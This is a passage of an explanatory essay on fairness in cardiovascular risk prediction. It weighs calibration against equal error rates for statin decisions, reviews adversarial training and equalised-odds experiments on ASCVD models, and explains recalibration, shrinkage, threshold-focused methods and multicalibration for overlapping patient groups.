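Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people above the threshold who have an event. If two groups have the same PPV but different event rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal PPV at a threshold, at least one of these error rates had to differ between the groups.

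But calibrated groups can have different PPVs. Groups A and D are both perfectly calibrated, and their PPVs are 13.9% and 15.5%. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) used the distinction between calibration and equal PPV to show that a calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates at one chosen threshold, if the underlying predictions are informative enough.

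For example, suppose we give everyone in group D who scores 3%, 6% or 9% a new score of 6%, which is their average risk. In group A, we randomly choose one in six of the people who score 6% and give them and everyone who scores 9% a new score of 8.3%, again their average risk. Both groups are still calibrated, and at the 7.5% threshold both now have a true positive rate of 68% and a false positive rate of 37%.

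The new score is worse for patients. Of every 10,000 members of group D, 2,000 with a true risk of 9% no longer qualify for a statin, although members of group A with the same risk still do. At the 27.5% risk reduction that Pfohl and colleagues assumed, treatment would have prevented about 50 heart attacks and strokes among those 2,000 people.

The loss can be smaller in other settings. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to a simulated lender and required only equal true positive rates (the share of creditworthy applicants in each group who get a loan). The rate rose from 66% to 73% for less educated applicants and fell from 80% to 73% for more educated ones, while the lender's loss increased by about 3%. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes a similar method that replaces some people's predictions with their group's average.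 It keeps the score calibrated but makes it less accurate for one group, and does not guarantee equal error rates.

### What error rates measure in statin treatment

A false positive in preventive treatment usually isn't a mistake. In group A, 3,500 of every 10,000 people qualify for a statin, and 3,015 of those 3,500 would have stayed free of events without it. Recommending treatment at a 9% risk means accepting that 91 of every 100 people treated at that risk would not have had an event, and nobody can identify them in advance.

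Error rates also depend on people whose treatment is never in doubt. Suppose the 4,000 members of group A who score 3% all gave up smoking, and both their score and their true risk fell to 1%. No treatment decision would change, but the true positive rate would rise from 64% to 72%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality, and argues that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, measuring each person's risk accurately is expected to produce unequal error rates.

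Equal error rates still have intuitive appeal. Among people who will have a heart attack or stroke, 36% of those in group A fall below the treatment threshold, compared with 16% of those in group D. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the principle behind this concern, that people with the same eventual outcome should get comparable treatment regardless of group.

Doctors have to decide whether to treat before they know the outcome. To bring the groups' error rates close together, they could start treating group A at a score of 6%, giving it rates of 84% and 58%, or wait until 15% to treat group D, giving it rates of 68% and 37%. Either way, some patients with the same risk would get different advice. If statins are worth taking at a 6% risk, as the guideline panels' figures suggest, that is a reason to lower the threshold for both groups.

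An auditor can test whether a gap in error rates comes only from the mix of patients. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting one population so that its scores have the same distribution as another's. If group A's members are weighted to match group D's scores, their error rates become 84% and 57%, the same as group D's. Any remaining gap would mean that the same score corresponded to different event rates in the two groups. The test cannot show that the score is good, because a poor model can pass it.

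### Experiments with cardiovascular risk models

Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019) tried to build equal error rates into a risk model in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, the first of a series of experiments at Stanford. They used the records of 250,509 patients aged 40 or older, of whom 3,388 had an ASCVD event during an average follow-up of 2.9 years.

The method, called adversarial training, uses two neural networks. One predicts each patient's risk. The other predicts the patient's group from that risk and the patient's actual outcome. Training penalises the first network when the second is accurate. If the second network's predictions become no better than chance, the risk scores have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome, so the groups have equal error rates at every threshold.

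The researchers trained separate models for race, gender and age. The table shows the variation in error rates between groups at a threshold of 7.5%, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The model without adversarial training had a C statistic of 0.773.

| Groups | Variation in false negative rate | Variation in false positive rate | C statistic after training |
|---|---|---|---|
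| Race | 0.27 before, 0.04 after | 0.45 before, 0.56 after | 0.742 |
| Gender | 0.12 before, 0.01 after | 0.48 before, 0.23 after | 0.743 |
| Age | 0.35 before, 0.04 after | 0.93 before, 0.52 after | 0.694 |

Pfohl and colleagues wrote that training greatly reduced the variation in both error rates, but their figures show that false positive rates became more uneven across racial groups, possibly because the 30,300 patients with no recorded race had an unusually low event rate. Training mainly shifted this group's scores towards those of the other groups, and disturbed the close match among the remaining groups.

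The 7.5% threshold fit the data poorly. The guideline applies it to ten-year risk, but the model predicted events over about three years, and only 1.35% of patients had one. Few patients would have scored above 7.5%, so false negative rates could have been similar simply because the model missed most events in every group.

Pfohl and colleagues also reported no loss of calibration, because the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.0143 to between 0.0136 and 0.0138. This score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Giving every patient the average risk of 1.35% would produce a score of about 0.0133, better than any of the trained models, so the improvement is weak evidence that calibration was preserved. The researchers urged caution about equalised odds and noted that they had not examined its effect on patients' long-term health.

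#### Recalibration compared with equalised odds

In 2022, a Stanford team compared equalised odds with recalibration by group, using data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six US research cohorts. The team trained a new ten-year ASCVD model and then made two adjusted versions. One adjusted the finished scores separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men. The other added a training penalty for differences in error rates between these groups at 7.5% and 20%. The table shows the threshold calibration error for everyone combined:

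| Model | TCE at 7.5% (points) | TCE at 20% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Recalibrated by group | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained for equalised odds | +3.3 | −23.6 |

In the equalised odds model, a score of 7.5% corresponded to a true risk of 4.2%, and a score of 20% to a true risk of 43.6%. Doctors using the model would have started statins too early and intensified them far too late. Its C statistic was 0.822, almost the same as the unadjusted model's 0.827. The equalised odds penalty did make false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold more similar across groups, reducing their standard deviation from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points.

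Recalibration improved the score at 7.5% in every group, but results at 20% were mixed. The TCE for Black men went from +3.3 points to −7.1, so the recalibrated score underestimated their risk. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of −1.6 to +6.6 and −19.6 to +0.8. The team had only 2,562 people to recalibrate the score for all four groups and another 2,562 to test it, and few of them had scores near 20%. Recalibration also widened the gaps in false negative rates at 7.5%, as expected from the conflict between the standards.

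#### Comparing training methods by net benefit

Also in 2022, Pfohl and colleagues used the insurance claims of 5.8 million people to examine what such adjustments would do for patients. They compared four ways to train a model of ten-year ASCVD risk:

- Pooled training fits one model to everyone.
- Separate training fits one model to each group.
- Penalised training discourages differences between groups in the C statistic or in the accuracy of predicted probabilities.
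- Worst-group training gives extra weight to the groups for which the model currently performs worst.

Pooled training usually gave the highest C statistic in every group. Separate training came close in large groups, while the penalised and worst-group methods usually did substantially worse. Some alternatives improved calibration in some groups, which slightly raised net benefit at 7.5% or 20%. But once the researchers corrected each group's threshold for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than pooled training.

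Before a penalty for unequal error rates was added to the model, error rates followed event rates, with Black patients having the highest true and false positive rates and Asian patients the lowest. A weak penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the original model had overestimated risk. A strong penalty made the error rates nearly equal by moving everyone's score towards the average. The model then overestimated risk in low-risk patients and underestimated it in high-risk patients, and net benefit fell sharply in every group.

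Most of that loss came from miscalibration, so adjusting the thresholds recovered much of it. But the adjustment also made the error rates about as unequal as in the original model, or more so. Much of the apparent fairness had come from applying the 7.5% and 20% thresholds to scores that no longer matched patients' actual risk.

This experiment is the most informative of the three for treatment decisions because it estimates benefit to patients. However, part of its result follows from assuming that the guideline threshold is also the break-even risk in every group. The size of the loss comes from the data, as does the finding that fairness penalties did not produce a model good enough to make up for it.

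#### What has changed since

All three experiments used thresholds that the 2026 guideline has replaced, and none tested PREVENT, so the exact losses may be different today. Equal calibration still conflicts with equal error rates. At the new 5% threshold, group A would have a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 58%, compared with 95% and 78% for group D.

The theoretical case against using equal performance as a test has also strengthened. In 2025, Pfohl and colleagues showed that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will generally perform differently across groups. Reporting standards have moved towards more fairness analysis but have not settled on a measure. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* notes that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, now emphasises fairness, and it lists both equalised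 odds and equal calibration among the criteria. Neher and Wolfson say the choice depends on how doctors will use the score.

### Objections to calibration as a standard

The main argument for calibration is that doctors can act on the score without knowing a patient's group, though a calibrated score can still be unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means a higher true risk in one group, a doctor who knows this has a reason to treat the groups differently. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly argues that decisions based on a score miscalibrated in this way are systematically less justified for one group.

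#### A calibrated score can be uninformative

Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank could base its risk score on an applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If people of different races in the same neighbourhood default at the same rate, the score is calibrated by race. The bank could still use it to turn away creditworthy people who live in high-risk neighbourhoods.

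The same thing can happen with a cardiovascular score. A score that gave every member of group A the group's average risk, 7.55%, would be perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 7.5%, everyone in the group would qualify for a statin, including the 40% whose true risk is 3%. If 7.5% is also the break-even risk, net benefit would fall from 61.2 event-equivalents per 10,000 people to 1.4. A less extreme version could arise by accident if doctors order fewer tests for one group, because the score would then be based on less information about that group's members.

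A score can be calibrated in both groups but less informative for one of them, which is a good reason not to audit calibration alone. It is a weaker reason to demand equal error rates, since a developer could meet that demand by making the score equally uninformative for the other group. Corbett-Davies and Goel instead recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. An auditor can look for a less informative score by comparing within-group C statistics and by testing whether extra predictors would increase a group's net benefit.

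#### The outcome itself may be biased

A score can accurately predict the recorded outcome in every group even when that outcome is a poor measure of what doctors care about. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) describes an algorithm that was meant to find patients with high health needs but predicted their future healthcare costs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Checking calibration against costs would not have revealed this bias, because it came from the choice of outcome.

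Auditors check equal calibration and equal error rates against the same records, so both standards give misleading results if hospitals miss more heart attacks in one group. Pfohl and colleagues argued in 2022 that it is better to check calibration against another outcome that is less prone to this bias. Researchers found the problem with the cost algorithm in the same way.

Selection into the dataset can cause a similar problem. Pfohl and colleagues showed in 2025 that if a person's chance of being included depends on both outcome and group, a model can be calibrated in the dataset but not in the population it is meant for. An auditor cannot detect this from the dataset alone and needs outside knowledge of how people entered it.

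#### Calibration leaves the causes of unequal risk in place

A calibrated score reflects differences in risk between groups, even when they come from poverty, discrimination or poor access to care. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* gives the example of a calculator that predicts the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It gave African American and Hispanic women a lower chance, probably because of differences in income, education and insurance. Doctors who relied on it steered more of these women towards another caesarean, which usually carries more surgical risk and a longer recovery. The calculator's developers removed race from it in 2021.

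Statins differ from this example because a high predicted risk leads to an offer of preventive treatment. A score that accurately reflects the effects of deprivation therefore directs more treatment to the people whom deprivation harms. Underestimating their risk would leave them undertreated as well as deprived. The objection still has force, because statins do not reduce deprivation, and a health system could treat accurate scores as a substitute for reducing it. Equalising error rates would not reduce it either. Pfohl and colleagues recommend investigating the causes of unequal disease rates and acting on them directly.

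### When error rates are the better test

Paulus and Kent argue that the right standard depends on whether people have a reason to want a particular score. When deciding whether to take a statin, most patients want an accurate score, because unnecessary treatment and a preventable heart attack would both harm them. They call such decisions non-polar and consider an unbiased prediction sufficient. In a polar decision, one end of the scale is always better for the person. For example, a defendant wants to be rated at low risk of reoffending, and a patient who needs a transplant wants a high priority.

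Error rates are most informative when a high score leads to a penalty or to coercion, such as involuntary commitment or an investigation for child abuse. Chouldechova shows that if everyone above a threshold gets the heavier of two penalties, the gap between two groups' average penalties among people who do not reoffend equals the difference between the penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the 24-point gap between groups A and D, if the heavier penalty is one year longer, people in group D who do not reoffend would receive penalties averaging almost three months longer than those of their counterparts in group A, even if the score is calibrated.

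Equal error rates are also a natural standard for tests that detect a condition a patient already has. Disease often causes the signs that a test detects, and those signs may be the same in every group even when the disease is more common in one of them. Paulus and Kent give the example of a test that is positive in 80% of people with a condition and 20% of people without it. A positive result means a 50% chance of having the condition in a group where 20% have it, and a 63% chance in a group where 30% have it. The test works equally well in both groups, and doctors can allow for the difference in how common the disease is. If the error rates differed, the test might be missing more disease in one group. Ten-year risk scores are different because they mostly use causes of disease, such as smoking and high blood pressure, to predict future events.

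Allocation is harder to judge when a service is scarce. Suppose a prevention clinic has room only for people who score 25%. It would reach 17% of future events in group A and 34% in group D, but people in both groups with scores of 9% and 15% would miss out. If the clinic's treatment worked as well as a statin and the break-even risk were 7.5%, excluding them would cause a net loss of about 37 event-equivalents per 10,000 members of group A and 60 per 10,000 members of group D. A calibrated score and a single threshold therefore leave the higher-risk group with the larger unmet need, but equalising the true positive rates would move places away from that group and increase its loss. Pfohl and colleagues say that patients and others affected should take part in deciding how to share limited places.

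One score may serve several of these purposes. Paulus and Kent note that doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to choose drug doses and to prioritise patients for transplants. If a health system used PREVENT both to decide who to offer statins and to allocate limited places in a prevention programme, an auditor would need to judge the two uses separately.

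## Recalibrating a risk score for one group or many

An auditor who finds that a score misstates risk in one group can often correct the score without changing the equation. Recalibration converts each score into a new one that matches observed event rates. For Group B, it is enough to add 0.4 to the logit of every score. This turns 6% into 8.7%, the true risk of people with that score, and moves 2,500 of every 10,000 members above the old 7.5% statin threshold.

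In real data, the auditor has to estimate the correction, and an estimate from too few patients can leave a group's scores worse calibrated than before. Overlapping groups are harder still to recalibrate, because adjusting the scores for women also changes the scores of older women and women in deprived areas.

### Finding the cause first

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, warn against adjusting a model as soon as it fails a calibration check, without asking why it failed. They imagine a model, built on hospital A's data, that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated because the pathologists there assess tumours differently. If hospital B recalibrates the model and others adopt the new version, predictions get worse wherever pathologists work as they do at hospital A. If hospital B is about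 to adopt hospital A's methods, the new version will soon be miscalibrated at hospital B too.

Statins started during follow-up and unrecorded heart attacks can also make an accurate score look wrong. Recalibrating to the recorded rates would build those errors into the score, so an auditor has to correct the event rates before adjusting any predictions.

Other causes of miscalibration do justify recalibration. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* explains that the effects of established risk factors are generally similar across populations, but the overall level of risk differs. Cohorts may date from a time when heart attacks were more common, or consist of unusually healthy volunteers. In these cases, it makes sense to keep the equation's coefficients and reset the overall level of risk.

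### Correcting one group

The auditor begins by dividing the data at random into one part for estimating the correction and another for testing it. The simplest correction changes only the intercept:

logit s′ = a + logit s

Here s is the old score, s′ is the new one, and the auditor chooses a so that the group's mean new score equals its event rate. In group B, a is 0.4. This would raise a score of 9% to 12.9%, which is in the high-risk band under the 2026 thresholds.

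A single intercept correction for everyone would leave both groups miscalibrated. If groups A and B were the same size, the best common correction would be about 0.21. It would reduce group B's average underestimate from 3.1 percentage points to 1.55, but group A, which was perfectly calibrated, would have an average overestimate of 1.55 points. A score of 6% would become 7.3%, so group B patients with that score, whose true risk is 8.7%, would still fall below the 7.5% treatment threshold.

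For equations that model the time until an event, researchers often reset the baseline instead. The PCE have the form

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(L − L̄)

where L is the patient's weighted sum of risk factors, L̄ is its average, and S₀ is the chance that someone with an average sum stays free of events for ten years. Replacing S₀ and L̄ with local values recalibrates the equation. If S₀ falls from 0.95 to 0.93, the predicted risk at the average rises from 5% to 7%, and someone with twice the average hazard goes from 9.8% to 13.5%.

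Recalibration can overshoot. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* reports applying a Framingham diabetes equation to 1,401 people. The original equation predicted that 2.0% would develop diabetes and the recalibrated one predicted 16.9%, while the observed figure was 7.8%. Comparing the new mean prediction with the event rate is enough to catch an error this large.

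#### Adding a slope

An intercept does almost nothing for group C, whose average error is already close to zero. That group needs a slope as well:

logit s′ = a + b × logit s

When a is −0.694 and b is 0.7, a score of 3% becomes 4.2% and a score of 25% becomes 18.8%. Both adjustments preserve the ranking of patients within the group, as long as b is positive.

*Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (Gulati, Brazil and colleagues, 2021) tested 63 published models in 88 comparisons, using data from up to four clinical trials per model. The median calibration slope was 0.62, so most predictions were too extreme. Updating the intercept reduced average calibration error by a median of 57%, and updating the slope as well reduced it by 97%. Re-estimating every coefficient brought no further improvement. The 97% is probably optimistic, because the researchers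 appear to have tested the updated models on the same data they used to update them.

*Re-estimation improved the performance of two Framingham cardiovascular risk equations* used a nationwide registry in which the PCE considerably underestimated five-year risk. Recalibration improved the predictions, and re-estimation brought them close to perfect calibration. Most groups in an audit are too small to support as many new coefficients as a registry of that size can.

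Estimating even one slope requires a fairly large sample. In a group like A, 1,000 people with known outcomes give a 95% interval of about ±0.3 around the slope, which is too wide to distinguish 0.8 from 1. A reasonable rule is to add the slope only if it improves predictions for patients whose data were not used to estimate it.

#### Flexible curves

Adjusting a model's intercept and slope can still leave errors in the middle of the risk range. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* recalibrated four models in three cohorts. Afterwards, the ratios of expected to observed events and the calibration slopes were all close to 1, but the average calibration error was still between 0.5 and 2.3 points. Some of that remains because absolute error is biased upward in finite samples.

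A spline or isotonic regression can correct the remaining error if there are enough patients, but may also fit chance variation. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, add that the new score should never fall as the old one rises. They regard a curve that dips as a new model rather than a recalibration, because it would reverse the risk ranking of some patients. Isotonic regression always meets this condition, but an ordinary spline may not.

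### How a small sample can make a group worse

Suppose an auditor doesn't know that the score is perfectly calibrated for group A and estimates an intercept from 200 members of the group. About 15 of them should have an event. In more than one sample in ten, chance alone will produce 20 or more. With 20 events, the estimated intercept is 0.33, which turns a score of 6% into 8.1%. A quarter of the group would then qualify for a statin at the 7.5% threshold, although their true risk is 6%.

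Too few events would cause the opposite error, lowering people with a 9% risk below the threshold. The table shows how often an intercept correction would move people in group A across the 7.5% threshold in either direction:

| People with known outcomes | Chance of a wrong move across 7.5% |
|---|---|
| 200 | About 40% |
| 1,000 | About 9% |
| 5,000 | Under 0.1% |

In group B, an estimate based on a sample of the same size, also 200 people, would probably help, because the group's scores are so far from the true risks. It would bring them closer about nine times in ten. The auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of group they are dealing with.

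Shrinkage is a compromise. It moves each group's estimated correction towards the correction for the whole population, and moves it furthest in small groups:

a(shrunk) = a(all) + w × [a(group) − a(all)]

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the group's estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true corrections across groups, which the auditor estimates from all the groups together. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the population as a whole needs no correction. With 200 people in a group, SE is about 0.24 and w is about 0.4. Group A's mistaken correction falls from 0.33 to 0.13, so a score of 6% becomes 6.8% and stays below the threshold.

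But shrinkage also weakens corrections that a group needs. If the 200 people came from group B and produced an estimate of exactly 0.4, shrinkage would reduce it to 0.17. The score of 6% would become 7.0%, still below 7.5%, although the true risk is 8.7%. With 5,000 people, w would be about 0.95 and the new score 8.5%. Shrinkage reduces error on average across groups, but a small group that really differs from the rest keeps much of its error until more data are available. The auditor should report such groups separately instead of treating their scores as corrected.

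### Calibrating at the threshold

Mishra and colleagues prove that a recalibrated score has the highest net benefit any recalibration can achieve if and only if it is calibrated at the treatment threshold. Like most work on net benefit, the proof assumes that the threshold is also the break-even risk.

Ordinary logistic recalibration fits the whole range of scores, so its risk estimates can be inaccurate at the treatment threshold. Two proposed alternatives are weighted and constrained recalibration. Weighted recalibration gives more weight to patients whose estimated event rate is close to the threshold. Constrained recalibration chooses the best-fitting intercept and slope from the pairs whose net benefit is within one standard error of the highest achievable value.

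In simulations with a 30% threshold, both new methods helped most in large samples. In one example where the original score underestimated risk at the threshold, its net benefit was 0.43 of the theoretical maximum. With 5,000 people, ordinary recalibration raised this to 0.46, and each new method raised it to 0.50. With 500 people, the weighted method did no better than ordinary recalibration.

Mishra and colleagues then recalibrated the PCE in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis. Ordinary recalibration was good enough for the 4,830 eligible participants as a whole. Among the 538 eligible Black men, the PCE predicted an average risk of 12.5%, but 7.1% had an event. The last column shows the original PCE score that the published corrections would change to 7.5%.

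| Method | Share of maximum net benefit | Original PCE score that becomes 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.18 | 7.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 13.4% |
| Weighted | 0.30 | 11.4% |
| Constrained | 0.21 | 13.1% |

Ordinary recalibration corrected the average error without improving treatment decisions. The weighted version looks best, but its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.58, and only about 38 of these men had an event. By all three methods, a PCE score of 7.5% overstated these men's risk, but the data are too sparse to choose between cut-offs of 11% and 13%.

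After recalibrating by any method, the auditor should measure TCE for each group and threshold in the data set aside at the start. The average can improve while the error for one group gets worse, as the Stanford team found when recalibration by group left a larger error at 20% for Black men. If TCE does not shrink, or its interval is too wide to tell, the auditor should keep a simpler correction or leave the score unchanged.

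### Overlapping groups

Correcting a risk score separately for each group works when each patient belongs to only one group. But a 62-year-old woman in a deprived area belongs to at least three, and each may need a different correction. Splitting patients into every combination of characteristics avoids the conflict but soon produces groups too small to use.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a way to correct overlapping groups together. Let C be a list of groups, sᵢ the score of person i, pᵢ that person's true risk and α the largest acceptable error. The weaker condition, multiaccuracy, limits the signed average error in every group:

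| average of (sᵢ − pᵢ) over group S | ≤ α, for every S in C

Multicalibration applies the same limit at every score v within every group:

| v − average of pᵢ among members of S who score v | ≤ α, for every S in C and every v

The formal definition allows up to a fraction α of each group to break the rule, because only a few people have some scores. Group C would pass a test of multiaccuracy with α set at 0.1 points but fail multicalibration badly.

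Papers define acceptable error differently. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) multiply each error by the share of the population it affects. If a group makes up 1% of the population and the score understates every member's risk by 5 points, its error is only 0.05 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure error relative to the size of the group, which protects small groups better. An auditor who reads that a model has low multicalibration error should check whether the errors were weighted by population share.

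#### The algorithm

To achieve multiaccuracy, the algorithm goes through the list of groups and compares each group's mean score with its event rate. If the gap is too large, it shifts every score in the group by the difference. It repeats this until no group needs a shift.

Suppose four sets of 1,000 people all score 6%. The list of groups contains women, men, people in deprived areas and people in other areas. The scores for women are right on average, so the algorithm begins by raising those for men by 2 points:

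| | At the start | Men +2 | Deprived +2 | Not deprived −2 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not deprived | 6% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Women, deprived | 6% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Men, not deprived | 6% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Men, deprived | 6% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

One pass is enough here. If more men than women lived in deprived areas, the shifts for deprivation would change the averages for men and women, and the algorithm would have to correct them again.

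To achieve multicalibration, the algorithm also divides scores into narrow bands. It looks for a group and band with too much error, such as women who score between 5% and 6%, and shifts only those people's scores. It skips bands with very few members. Once the error is small enough in every remaining combination of group and band, it gives everyone in a band the band's average score.

The process must end because every shift brings the scores closer to the true risks. In the example, each shift moves 2,000 people by 2 points and removes the same amount of squared error, and no error remains after three shifts. In general, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of shifts needed for multiaccuracy is at most proportional to 1/(α²γ), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

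The algorithm checks calibration only in the groups on its list. Suppose the list contains women, men, deprived people and people who are not deprived. Suppose also that the true risks are 4% for women who are not deprived, 8% for deprived women, 8% for men who are not deprived and 4% for deprived men, and that these four subgroups are the same size. A score of 6% for everyone would be right on average for each listed group, so the algorithm would not change it, even though every person's score would be wrong by 2 percentage points. Adding "deprived women" to the list would expose the error.

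#### What it costs in data

Adding groups requires little extra data, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Tightening the error limit, α, requires much more. According to the bounds that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues derived, halving α takes about 4 times as much data for multiaccuracy and 45 times as much for multicalibration. Later methods reduced the multicalibration figure to 8, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a proof that this rate is essentially the best possible for finite lists of groups. The same paper shows that measuring a finished model's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than building a multicalibrated model.

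These are worst-case bounds, but they help explain why medical researchers have mostly tried multiaccuracy. Statin thresholds are only 2 to 5 points apart, so α has to be well below one point to be useful.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration adds less than 6α to a model's mean squared error. For cardiovascular risk, this is a weak guarantee. With α at one percentage point, the limit is 0.06, whereas giving everyone in group A the same average risk would produce an error of only about 0.003. More reassuringly, they show that if the algorithm changes a score substantially, the change makes it more accurate.

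*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes storing every shift in a list and applying the shifts in order to each new patient's score, so the doctor's software needs to know which groups the patient belongs to. Shifts within bands can also reverse the ranking of patients. If people who score between 5% and 6% need 2 more percentage points and those just above 6% need none, a patient at 5.9% moves to 7.9% and overtakes one at 6.1%. A slight rise in a patient's blood pressure could then lower their predicted risk.

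### Results in patients

In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) adapted the algorithm to the PCE in 1,021,041 patients. They formed groups from combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Calibration was initially good overall but poor in many groups. Recalibration reduced the variance of average calibration across groups by 98.8% for the PCE and by 94.3% for FRAX, a score that predicts bone fractures.

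The improvement is very large, but variance exaggerates it by squaring the differences. A 98.8% fall in variance is an 89% fall in the standard deviation, so if the groups' errors typically differed by 2 points before, they would differ by about 0.2 afterwards.

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes the design in more detail. The researchers fitted the corrections on 70% of patients and tested them on the other 30%, which guards against overfitting. Each group had at least 5,000 members, so the result does not apply to the small groups in which recalibration is riskiest. All patients came from the same Israeli health organisation, Clalit, and the researchers did not use an outside dataset.

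The 98.8% figure also doesn't measure how well the score works at a treatment threshold. If every group had group C's calibration curve and mix of patients, the variance of average calibration would be zero and the average error almost zero, but a score of 20% would still mean a true risk of 15.9%. Barda and colleagues examined calibration slopes and plots, which can reveal such errors. To know whether patients with the same true risk would get the same advice, an auditor would also need g(7.5%) in each group before and after recalibration, and now g(3%), g(5%) and g(10%) for PREVENT.

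Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested whether the gains last when the patient population changes. They trained models, corrected them for multiaccuracy and applied them to patients unlike those in the original data. One experiment simulated a shift in time and place, and the other a shift caused by migration. On average, the correction reduced the mean error across groups by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7% in the new patients.

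So most of the benefit remained, though it seems smaller than in the earlier study. A 70.7% fall in variance is a 46% fall in the standard deviation, compared with 89% for the PCE in Barda's data. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and patients. Both also measured average calibration, and a change in patient mix could affect error at a threshold differently.

### When the extra processing is worthwhile

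Outside medicine, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether multicalibration does better than simply training a good model. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* reports about 40,000 experiments with eight datasets and ten types of model. Correcting a model requires data that could have been used to train it, so they trained the uncorrected models on that data as well. Models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. On some tasks, as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note, ordinary isotonic regression produced lower multicalibration error than the methods designed to reduce it.

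Specialised methods have done better in more recent tests. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that ordinary training sometimes left little to correct, but further processing generally lowered the error. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) trained models on incomplete or indirect outcome labels. These models were initially less well calibrated, and correction helped them most.

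The algorithms have also improved. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGrad* that multicalibration has seen limited use in industry because existing methods need a hand-written list of groups, cannot handle very large datasets, or make predictions worse in other ways. Their method, developed at Meta, trains a series of models, each taking the previous model's prediction as an extra input. It needs no list of groups and often improves other measures of accuracy. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon proved that methods of this kind can achieve multicalibration if the models in the series are flexible enough. However, more flexible models need more data.

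PREVENT is already trained, so an auditor can use local data to correct it without taking any away from training, unlike in the choice that Hansen and colleagues studied. The useful comparison is between multicalibration and simpler corrections, such as one intercept per group with shrinkage. A simpler correction is easier to explain and check, which favors it if it performs as well at the threshold in new data. A health system that trains its own model does have to divide its data between training and correction, and should test whether it needs a separate correction.

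### Local recalibration

Many researchers recommend recalibrating risk scores to local patients. In New England, one team adapted PREVENT to the health records of 95,326 people with no earlier ASCVD. They trained a machine learning model on age, sex and the PREVENT score, and constrained it to preserve the known direction of each risk factor's effect. In 38,137 patients held out for testing, PREVENT failed a calibration test overall and in each sex, while the adapted version passed and was better calibrated than a traditional recalibration. At a threshold of 7.5%, the adapted version changed the risk category of 11.5% of patients.

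The results by race are less certain. Calibration stayed the same or improved in Asian, Black and white patients, but the test group included only 935 Asian and 2,153 Black patients, too few for a precise O/E ratio. The calibration test was also a version of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which a miscalibrated score can pass in a small group because there are few events.

Hong and colleagues found that local adaptation helped much less at Duke. In Singapore, *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports that recalibration improved the white version of the PCE for both sexes and every ethnic group in one cohort. In a second Singaporean cohort, the recalibrated equation still did better than the original but misestimated risk in Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

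Swaminathan and colleagues question what "local" should mean, since patients in two parts of New York City may differ more from each other than patients in New York State differ from those in Nebraska. Separate studies at every hospital would be too expensive, and many hospitals have too few patients for them. They argue that it is more useful to know why a score is miscalibrated, because the same correction can then apply wherever that cause is present. For example, if a score underestimates risk where deprivation is high, a correction for deprivation could work in many cities, though local data are still necessary to check that it does.

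### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration with an intercept and a positive slope leaves the ranking within a group unchanged, so it cannot correct poor ranking. In the trials that Gulati and colleagues used, the models' median C statistic was 0.63, compared with 0.77 at development. At thresholds of half or twice the average event rate, more than 20% of the models did worse than treating everyone or treating no one, even after complete re-estimation. This matters for the 2026 guideline because its 3% threshold is less than half the average risk in a group like A.

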